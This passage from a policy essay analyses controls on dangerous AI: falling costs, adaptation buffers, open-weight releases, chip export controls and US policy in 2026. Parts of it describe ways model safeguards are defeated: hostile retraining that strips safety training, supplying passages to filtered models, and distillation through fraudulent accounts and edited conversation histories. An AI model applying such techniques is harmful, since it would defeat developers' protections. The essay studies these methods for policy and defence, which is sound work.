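| 2-fold | $6.3 million | 6.6 years | 10.0 years | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | $1.2 million | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | $10,000 | 2.0 years | 3.0 years | 1.0 year |
| 60-fold | $8 | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 0.6 years |

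The implausible figure of $8 suggests that costs cannot keep falling sixtyfold a year for four years, even if they have recently fallen that fast. The rates above are for total cost, while most published estimates cover only algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the computation that a dollar buys doubles every two years, the cost falls about 4.2-fold a year and the delay shrinks to 1.6 years.

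As long as the cost keeps falling, a control that raises it by a fixed multiple only delays the point at which a given budget is enough. Permanently denying access to a fixed capability is therefore very hard, unless the control tightens as fast as costs fall or costs stop falling before the capability becomes affordable. Slowing the decline in cost would also help. In the table, slowing it from threefold to twofold delays the $1 million model slightly longer than a control that raises the cost tenfold, though it would probably require the limits on research that Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

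The same arithmetic is evidence against the claim that controls achieve nothing. At the rates Ho considers most plausible, a tenfold control gives defenders at least seven months, and possibly more than three years. Whether that delay justifies the control depends on how defenders use it.

### Using the adaptation buffer

Toner proposes treating the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an adaptation buffer, in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. She supports limited controls that lengthen this buffer, including the current practice of keeping new frontier models private for months or years. The buffer can also start earlier if developers can forecast a capability. Toner thinks this has already happened with models that help novices make known pathogens, since OpenAI warned that its Deep Research system was close to doing so.

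*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to plan adaptation, which it compares to building flood defences, and it compares controls on AI to cutting carbon emissions. Harm from AI follows a chain in which someone develops a capability, others obtain it, somebody uses it dangerously, the use succeeds, and wider damage follows. Adaptation acts on the last three steps. For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving up access to weapon designs. The company can hide its employees' contact details (avoidance). It can also train staff to spot such messages and require a second person's approval to open sensitive files (defence). Finally, it can plant false documents among the real ones, so that whoever buys the stolen designs can't trust them (remedy).

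People disagree about whether defenders can move fast enough. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (August 2026), Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls that overstated, and points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both could be right, since a good defence spreads quickly only among organisations able to install it.

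Some buffers have already become very short. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. The published fixes revealed the flaws, so the model did not have to discover them. In such cases, defenders have only the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

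There is no sign yet of a general rise in harm. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes polls in June and September 2026 that found no detectable increase in the share of American adults experiencing cyber incidents. But these polls would miss an attack on a power company, and the strongest hacking models were still closed at the time.

Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, and she is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. That is a reason to want more delay, so it counts against opposing controls altogether. If a hospital needs two years to secure its systems and has seven months, a control that adds a year and a half would give it enough time. But the control would have to do more than raise the cost of training, because an attacker who can download the model does not need to train one.

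## What can be controlled after a model exists: copying, theft and distillation

An attacker who cannot afford to train a dangerous model may still be able to download one, steal one, or train a cheaper imitation on an existing model's answers. How easy this is depends largely on what the original developer does with the model after training.

### Why a release is permanent

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from Hugging Face more than 3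 million times a month. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was found after its release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. It was eventually withdrawn, but copies continued to circulate widely.

Publishing a model's weights also removes many of the safeguards that a commercial model has. An online chatbot usually combines a model that generates answers with separate filters that check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. The weights contain only the model. A developer can publish the filters too, which helps businesses that want them, but anyone running the model privately can leave them off. The developer also can't monitor private use, because the requests no longer pass through its servers.

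Some forensic tools still work after a model is released. Casper and colleagues describe methods that infer a model's ancestry from its weights alone, and watermarks that developers can build into the weights. Both could help researchers trace how a model spreads and owners enforce a licence, but they do not stop anyone from running a copy.

A developer that is unsure about a model can release it in stages, for example by keeping some of its layers on a company server while users run the rest. This gives the developer time to discover unexpected uses before publishing everything. But attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden portion, and the constant communication with the server slows the model down. The developer could also publish the model in encrypted form, so that it works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. But current methods work only on models with tens of millions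 of parameters (roughly, weights), thousands of times fewer than gpt-oss-120b has.

The permanence of a release is close to a law of nature, but the release itself is the owner's decision.

### Making safeguards survive retraining

If filters and monitoring do not come with a published model, any lasting protection has to be in the weights. Retraining easily undoes ordinary safety training, which mostly stops a model from outputting information without removing it from the weights.

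Researchers have tried to make safety training harder to undo, for instance by simulating attacks during training or by scrambling the model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Developers often report that these defences survive thousands of steps (individual adjustments of the weights) of hostile retraining. But Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers test the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred steps. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with special defences, and found at least one effective way to undo each model's safeguards while largely preserving its abilities. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

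A different approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. The filter first searched every document for terms typical of such material. About 92 percent contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The strictest version discarded the rest. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents used in the last phase of training and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

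The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests, but much worse on questions about biology relevant to weapons. O'Brien and colleagues then retrained them on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, more than ten times as many as the best defences added after training. Retraining on harmless encyclopedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly broke a leading defence added after training.

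However, a model that lacks knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it. The filtered models did well on questions they could not answer unaided when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding one of the older defences largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the added danger may be limited, because a person who can find the right passage could also read it without the model. This argument is weaker if the model can combine many papers that a novice would not understand.

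Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when developers remove a whole field of science, and poorly for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as rudeness. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. One attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective, which suggests that its success depends heavily on the details. The tests in *Deep Ignorance* were mostly multiple-choice questions about background knowledge, so they do not directly measure how much a model would help someone trying to make a weapon.

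### Removable modules

Filtering removes knowledge from the model for every user, including vaccine researchers who need it. A developer could train a separate model for each kind of user, but this would be prohibitively expensive for frontier models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a project of the company AE Studio with Anthropic, proposes a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) that produces many versions of a model from one training run.

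GRAM adds small groups of artificial neurons, called modules, to each layer of the network, one for each dangerous subject. The layer's output is

h_out = Σ m_i E_i(h_in)

where h_in is the layer's input, E_1 is the general-purpose core, the other E_i are the modules, and each m_i is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module both help to predict the text. The module always learns from the paper, but the core learns from only some of this material, about half in the main experiment. Virology knowledge therefore collects mostly in the module, which the developer can later delete. With four modules, one training run yields 16 possible combinations.

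Roland and colleagues measure what a model retains after topics are deleted by how much training an ordinary model would need to predict the same text equally well. A score of 1 means that the altered model matches an ordinary model trained on everything, and 0.5 means that it matches one halfway through training. In a small test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.96 for separately filtered models. On one deleted topic, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering scored 0.65. Scores for deleted topics stay well above zero because predicting any text depends heavily on general knowledge of language.

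The next test used models with 800 million parameters and real texts on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. GRAM roughly matched filtering while using a fifth of the computation needed to train five filtered models. When half of the training data had no subject labels, GRAM did better, scoring 0.60 on deleted subjects compared with 0.85 for filtering (lower is better). A filter lets unlabelled virology papers through, but GRAM seems to direct much of what the model learns from them into the virology module.

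These results held for models of up to 5 billion parameters, and the gap in ability between keeping a subject and deleting it widened with size. But Roland and colleagues add that larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than smaller ones. Their simulated attacker was also weak, retraining the models on about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect a stronger attacker to recover part of the missing ability. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the work preliminary and says that no Claude model uses it. Nobody yet knows how well the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, or whether some dangerous knowledge is too entangled with useful knowledge to remove.

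If the method works at larger scales, a developer could release the general model without the virology module and offer the complete version online to vetted laboratories.

Even so, an attacker who wants to fill a gap in a published model's knowledge has to find suitable text and pay for the retraining. Casper and colleagues warn that thousands of steps of retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that it is unclear how hard the text would be to obtain. Developers therefore need to test what a hostile user could turn a model into before they release it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss by retraining it for malicious tasks. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI reported that the altered versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability. As of August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before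 release.

### How well laboratories can guard their weights

A developer that keeps its weights private still has to protect them from theft. The standard reference is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It identifies 38 ways of attacking a developer's systems, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report also defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should be able to stop.

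| Security level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

Laboratories do not publish their security levels, so outsiders have to estimate them. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk from the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), first published in May 2026, is the first detailed standard for SL5. It describes the attackers that SL5 must stop as having state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public.

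If the talk's estimate is right, a determined state could probably steal a leading model, and a sophisticated criminal group might. Reaching SL3 would be a large step toward the main goal of Hendrycks and colleagues, which is to keep dangerous models from terrorists. But SL3 would not be enough if a state stole a model and then published it or passed it on.

Preventing theft depends mainly on spending, at least up to SL4. Companies have good commercial reasons to guard their most valuable asset, but *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, gives two reasons why they will spend too little. First, much of the harm from a breach falls on others. If a foreign government hid a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits would not suffer. Second, a company that invests heavily in security by itself may fall behind rivals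 that don't. Both problems are political in the sense used earlier, since a government could require every leading developer to meet the same standard or help pay for it. SL5 is less certain to be reached this way, because money cannot quickly produce security techniques that do not yet exist.

Guarding a model's weights does not protect the techniques and know-how used to build it. A later RAND report on these "algorithmic insights" points out that a company can keep its weights in one secure place, whereas insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Engineers who change jobs can hardly avoid taking know-how with them, even though they cannot easily take the weights. A rival that learns a better training method needs fewer chips and less data.

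### Distillation: learning from a model's answers

A distiller sends a stronger model many prompts, collects the responses and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The responses may be finished answers, step-by-step reasoning, or the stronger model's scores for other answers. Some distillers also ask for new practice tasks, on which their own model can train by trial and error. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper versions for customers.

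The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the prompts with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

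Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it holds most of the evidence it cites, such as internet addresses and account data. Other evidence suggests the practice is widespread. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. The Trump administration has also accused Chinese companies of extracting technical features from American models and promised a crackdown.

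Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objects to treating distillation as wrongdoing. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) quotes his principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" and his warning that the United States will not lead if it restricts itself here. He has a point about the technique, which Reuters notes is not illegal and is common outside China too. His principle is less convincing as a defence of using false accounts, and it does not oblige a company to answer anyone who asks. It also does not address safeguards. Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's protections, and that would be true even if the distiller had permission.

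Distillation transfers a model's abilities more slowly than theft does, because the student model has to learn from examples and usually ends up weaker. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a July 2026 company statement that distillation can bring China within a few months of the United States but not level with it. If so, stricter limits on access could lengthen the lag between closed and open models.

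*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic tightened its defences against distillation in October 2026. It stopped users from editing conversation history, a method distillers had used to extract reasoning, and blocked older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. It also uses a two-stage detector for bulk extraction, which it says has a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. Suspected distillers face shrinking quotas, bans, and charges for some requests that return nothing useful. Anthropic said the measures cut the reasoning outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 percent. If so, a distiller would need 10 to 100 times as many requests to collect as much as before.

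These defences reduce Anthropic's revenue, take engineering time and inconvenience some honest customers. Distillers may also move to less protected services, so Anthropic has urged other American providers to adopt similar measures. A provider that sells useful answers to the public cannot completely prevent distillation, but it can decide whom to serve, how much of the model's reasoning to reveal and how much to spend on catching abuse. A developer can close this route completely by keeping a model private, but then the model has no customers.

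Early signs suggest that stricter defences slow distillers down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in late November that Z.AI had missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. An unnamed person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. That same week, however, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5, and said that a new design let the smaller model match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

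## Chips as the point where control is most practical

Better safeguards against distillation held back GLM-5.5, and the Business Times also reported that new US limits on rented computing power could push the model's release into 2027. A company that learns from its rivals' answers still has to train its own model, and training one with trillions of parameters takes thousands of advanced chips.

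Training a frontier model depends on a supply chain where only one or a few companies can perform some of the steps, so Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI lacks a physical bottleneck is too broad. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* makes a similar claim when it calls AI "less like uranium and more like malware". The comparison suits a finished model but not the training of one.

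### How an advanced chip is made

A company such as Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. Its engineers arrange billions of transistors, tiny electrical switches, with design software that comes mainly from American suppliers. A factory then builds the chip in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, machines coat the disc with a light-sensitive film, project part of the design onto it, and etch the pattern into the material below. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that can print with it.

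TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make most of the world's leading AI chips. These chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours in September 2025, Toner suggested judging a control by what buyers will do if they are refused. A country that cannot buy light bulbs from one supplier will buy them from another, but ASML's EUV machines have no alternative supplier. Toner therefore finds the case for controlling chipmaking equipment more straightforward than the case for controlling chips. She thinks the United States has enforced the equipment controls poorly, partly because the argument over chips took up officials' limited attention.

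Chinese factories can make fairly advanced chips without EUV by exposing the same layer several times with older machines, which is slower and spoils more chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is limited to 5–7 nanometre-class manufacturing processes, which TSMC first used between 2018 and 2020. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking circuits vertically, but its first such AI chip will not arrive until 2030.

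### Why training is easier to see than copying

The model behind GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 750 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody outside the building can see someone copying them.

A large training site is much harder to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia cost $6.4 billion and can supply its computers with 170 megawatts, about as much as 140,000 American homes use on average. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to show that villages in the area were cleared to make way for data centres. Epoch AI estimated the site's computing capacity from these images, Huawei's disclosures, and a model that infers the site's power from its cooling equipment. Such methods show roughly how many chips a site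 could hold, but not what the chips are doing.

### What export controls have done

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. Epoch AI puts the capacity of Horinger, one of the largest Chinese AI data centres, at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. Cottier and Bye calculate that this is roughly 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

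Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. But it also finds that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued, the record would more than quadruple by early 2028, and Horinger would have less than 3 percent of the largest site's computing power.

Comparing the largest sites may exaggerate the gap between the countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that China had 15 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and the United States about 75 percent. Horinger also runs on Huawei's chips, so it shows what China can build for itself, not everything its companies can use. Customers in other countries can also rent a machine, so its location does not determine who uses it.

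The gap in chip production is wide too. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and conclude that export controls constrain its main ways of catching up. Memory is currently the tightest constraint. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and will still have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories make more. Even if Huawei then smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

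Chinese chips also come with weaker software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Developers can train on domestic chips, but at a higher cost. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

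So far, the controls have had far less effect on models than on hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were only about four months behind the best closed ones in the first half of 2026. This may be because computing power matters less than the designers of the controls assumed, or because Chinese companies have found ways around the shortage. The recent history of Moonshot, the Beijing laboratory behind the Kimi models, supports the second explanation.

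### How Chinese companies get around the controls

In July 2026, days after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of breaking export rules. He said Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips, used others in Thailand, and distilled Anthropic's Fable model (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). In November, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) described a reported deal for 32 servers with banned chips. Moonshot disputes the documents.

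No customs service can find every illegal shipment, so some smuggling is a technical limit on control. If each of the 32 servers held the usual eight chips, the deal covered only 256 chips, while the largest American sites have hundreds of thousands. Hiding a cluster that large would be far harder. How much is smuggled also depends on how closely governments make sellers check their customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States cannot enforce its existing rules without a system for identifying who uses the chips.

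Huawei used an even simpler method, according to Toner. It set up a front company that sent chip designs to TSMC, which manufactured a large stockpile of parts for Huawei despite the controls. Toner does not know whether TSMC lacked the right checks or deliberately ignored what was happening. Either way, better checks could have stopped it, because the designs were recognisably Huawei's.

Chinese companies could rent chips abroad largely because of a gap in US law. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) noted in early November that the law did not restrict cloud companies from selling computing power to Chinese customers. Officials knew about the gap. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to give the Commerce Department authority over remote access, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for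 Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains. By August, the department was mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies, even outside China. The Commerce Department opened another gap in May 2025, when its announcement that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion rule left the impression that these sales no longer needed a licence. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that the department clarified a year later that the requirement had remained in force throughout. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says that nobody knows how many chips were exported in the meantime and that data centres could keep using them.

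The government also chose to allow some sales to China itself. A January 2026 rule let exporters apply to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200, an older and weaker product than the GB300. The Federal Register notice requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* describes a cap of half the processing power shipped to American customers. That cap permits very large sales. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

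Restrictions on chips cannot prevent distillation, which Reuters describes as one way China is trying to offset the chip shortage. Only the companies that sell access to models can limit it directly.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department closed much of the rental gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. The requirement stays with the chips, so an owner who later starts serving such customers must also get a licence. Data centres that already serve them must get one within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, to continue.

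The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. Another exemption covers chips for systems that recommend products or posts. The same chips can train language models, so this exemption works only if someone checks how the customer uses them.

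Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Running all year at 40 percent of peak speed, that many chips would perform about 10^25 operations, around half of what outsiders estimate GPT-4 needed. With today's training methods, that is enough to train a considerably better model than GPT-4. The rule counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder to split a large training run between sites to stay below the threshold.

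The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reported that Moonshot abandoned a plan to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia the week the government announced the rule. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing power. This forecast is anonymous and describes a worst case, and the deadline for existing data centres has not yet passed. But it suggests that Moonshot has no adequate replacement for rented American chips, which is some evidence that the controls are not futile.

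### "If we do not sell, China will"

Opponents of chip controls often argue that customers who are refused chips will buy them from China instead. American companies used this argument in 2025 to defend provisional deals for large data centres in the Gulf. One deal would reportedly have brought hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's next-generation chips to the United Arab Emirates. Toner replied that China could not possibly make the same offer, because it was struggling to meet demand at home. She said that people who find the argument plausible look at a Chinese chip's advertised performance and forget to ask how many China can make.

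Later events support Toner's reply. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad. But the reply applies only to huge orders at current levels of production. Toner notes that foreign governments often want help with a particular task, which may need neither the best model nor many chips, so China could compete for that business sooner.

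A subtler version of the objection is that refusing to sell to China helps Chinese chipmakers by guaranteeing them customers. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) say the latest restrictions reduce access in the short term and add to Beijing's incentive to develop its own chips. Toner calls the size of this effect an open empirical question. By 2015, China was already planning for self-sufficiency, and it has since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on its chip industry, so American controls may have added little to its determination. But the controls may still have given Chinese chipmakers more customers, since a Chinese laboratory that cannot get Nvidia chips has to make do with Huawei's.

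Renting out chips is a compromise between selling them and refusing to. The owner keeps the hardware and can cut off a customer who misuses it, although the customer still gets the computing power until then. Toner thinks this is a reasonable balance for a government that wants both revenue and some control, but not for one that wants to limit China's access as much as possible.

### Checking an international limit on training

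A country and its allies can impose export controls on others, but if rival powers agreed to limit training, each would want proof that the others were complying. Inspectors would first need a list of the chips in each country, which could begin with serial numbers recorded at the few factories that make them. They could then compare the list with the chips in the data centres, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

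Inspectors would not have to check every chip. If 1 percent of the listed chips were missing, inspectors who checked n of them at random would have a 1 − 0.99^n chance of finding at least one missing. For n = 300, that is about 95 percent, whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or ten million.

It is hard to tell what a chip is computing, because companies use the same hardware to train models and to run them for customers. An operator could save the model's weights at regular intervals and keep a record of the training in between. An inspector could then choose an interval at random, repeat that part of the training on separate machines, and check whether the result matched the next saved weights. But no company wants a rival's inspectors to see its weights and data, so both sides would need to trust the machines that do the checking. A cruder method would limit the connections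 between groups of chips, so that each group could serve customers but could not exchange data with the others fast enough for a large training run.

Rival governments have never tried such a system. They would have to agree on what counts as training, which has become harder to distinguish from ordinary use because developers now do much of it by having a model attempt tasks repeatedly. They would also have to account for the millions of chips already sold. Random checks can only find problems among chips on the list, and Huawei's front company shows that even a manufacturer may not know whose chips it is making. Satellite images could help find a large undeclared site but would be much less useful for finding many small ones.

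### Running a model that is already public

Chip controls do very little to stop someone from running a published model. One server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips can hold about three copies of a 750-billion-parameter model in memory. Renting those eight chips would cost about $58 an hour at the late-November price of $7.19 per chip per hour quoted by The Business Times. The November rule does not apply to rentals this small, and some less capable models run on a single gaming chip.

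Toner makes a similar point about military uses. Drones and surveillance systems mostly rely on small chips or modest computing power, so she found it odd that American officials first justified controls on data-centre chips by citing China's human rights abuses and its army. She thinks the controls make more sense as a way to limit who can build the most advanced models.

The number of chips still matters to anyone who wants to run many copies of a model at once. A government that wanted 100,000 copies searching for software flaws would need a large data centre, and chip controls could keep it from getting one. A criminal group that needs only one copy can rent a server.

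## Whether governments are willing to impose controls

Chip controls do little about a model that anyone can download. Keeping a dangerous model from spreading therefore requires rules about release, and only governments can impose those on companies that object. Many people think governments never will, and the United States is the best test of that view. Between January 2025 and August 2026, it adopted controls on models, dropped them, said it had no plan to license models, and then forced two of the world's most capable models offline.

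### Why governments might never act

Any restriction on AI imposes a loss that is clear to those who bear it. A company barred from publishing or selling a model, for example, loses revenue immediately and can afford lobbyists. The benefit is spread among everyone who might otherwise have suffered an attack. Each person gains little, and nobody can point to an attack that was prevented, so hardly anyone campaigns for the restriction or bases their vote on it.

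Rivalry between states makes governments more reluctant to impose controls, because a country that restrains its own developers may lose customers and military advantage to a less cautious rival.

Even a willing government needs people who can test models and notice violations. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to gaps in that year's main executive order on AI, which left its central term, "covered frontier model", undefined and relied on existing budgets. The order told the Treasury to form a clearing house for software flaws, but the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in its next budget.

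If this account is right, governments will adopt few controls, exempt the best-organised interests, and soon give in to pressure to remove what remains.

### The retreat of 2025

Events in 2025 fit the prediction well. In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which contained the first American export controls on AI models but exempted published weights. The National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) notes that the administration issued the rule despite warnings from much of the technology industry.

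On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". The Commerce Department told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which let developers choose between open and closed release but promised federal support for open models. On the same day, President Trump signed an order to promote exports of American AI, from chips to applications. George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025) reproduces the order, whose stated purpose was to have the world adopt American technology and standards.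 These officials wanted AI to spread and were not trying to stop it.

### What Mythos changed

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and withheld it from general release. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House planned to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models.

At first the White House relied on informal pressure. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that it had no specific authority to block a model and no set threshold for when to do so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the White House's request over Mythos, at the risk of worsening an already poor relationship. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

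Industry lobbying seemed to weaken the executive order that followed. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. His reason, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), was concern that the policy could reduce America's technological edge. The government had considered a 90-day review of new models, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, but the final order allowed only 30 days.

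Under the order, which Trump signed on 2 June, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as covered frontier models. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they offer it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) states that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing of a model's development, publication or release.

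Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, its two newest models, without a licence. The ban applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

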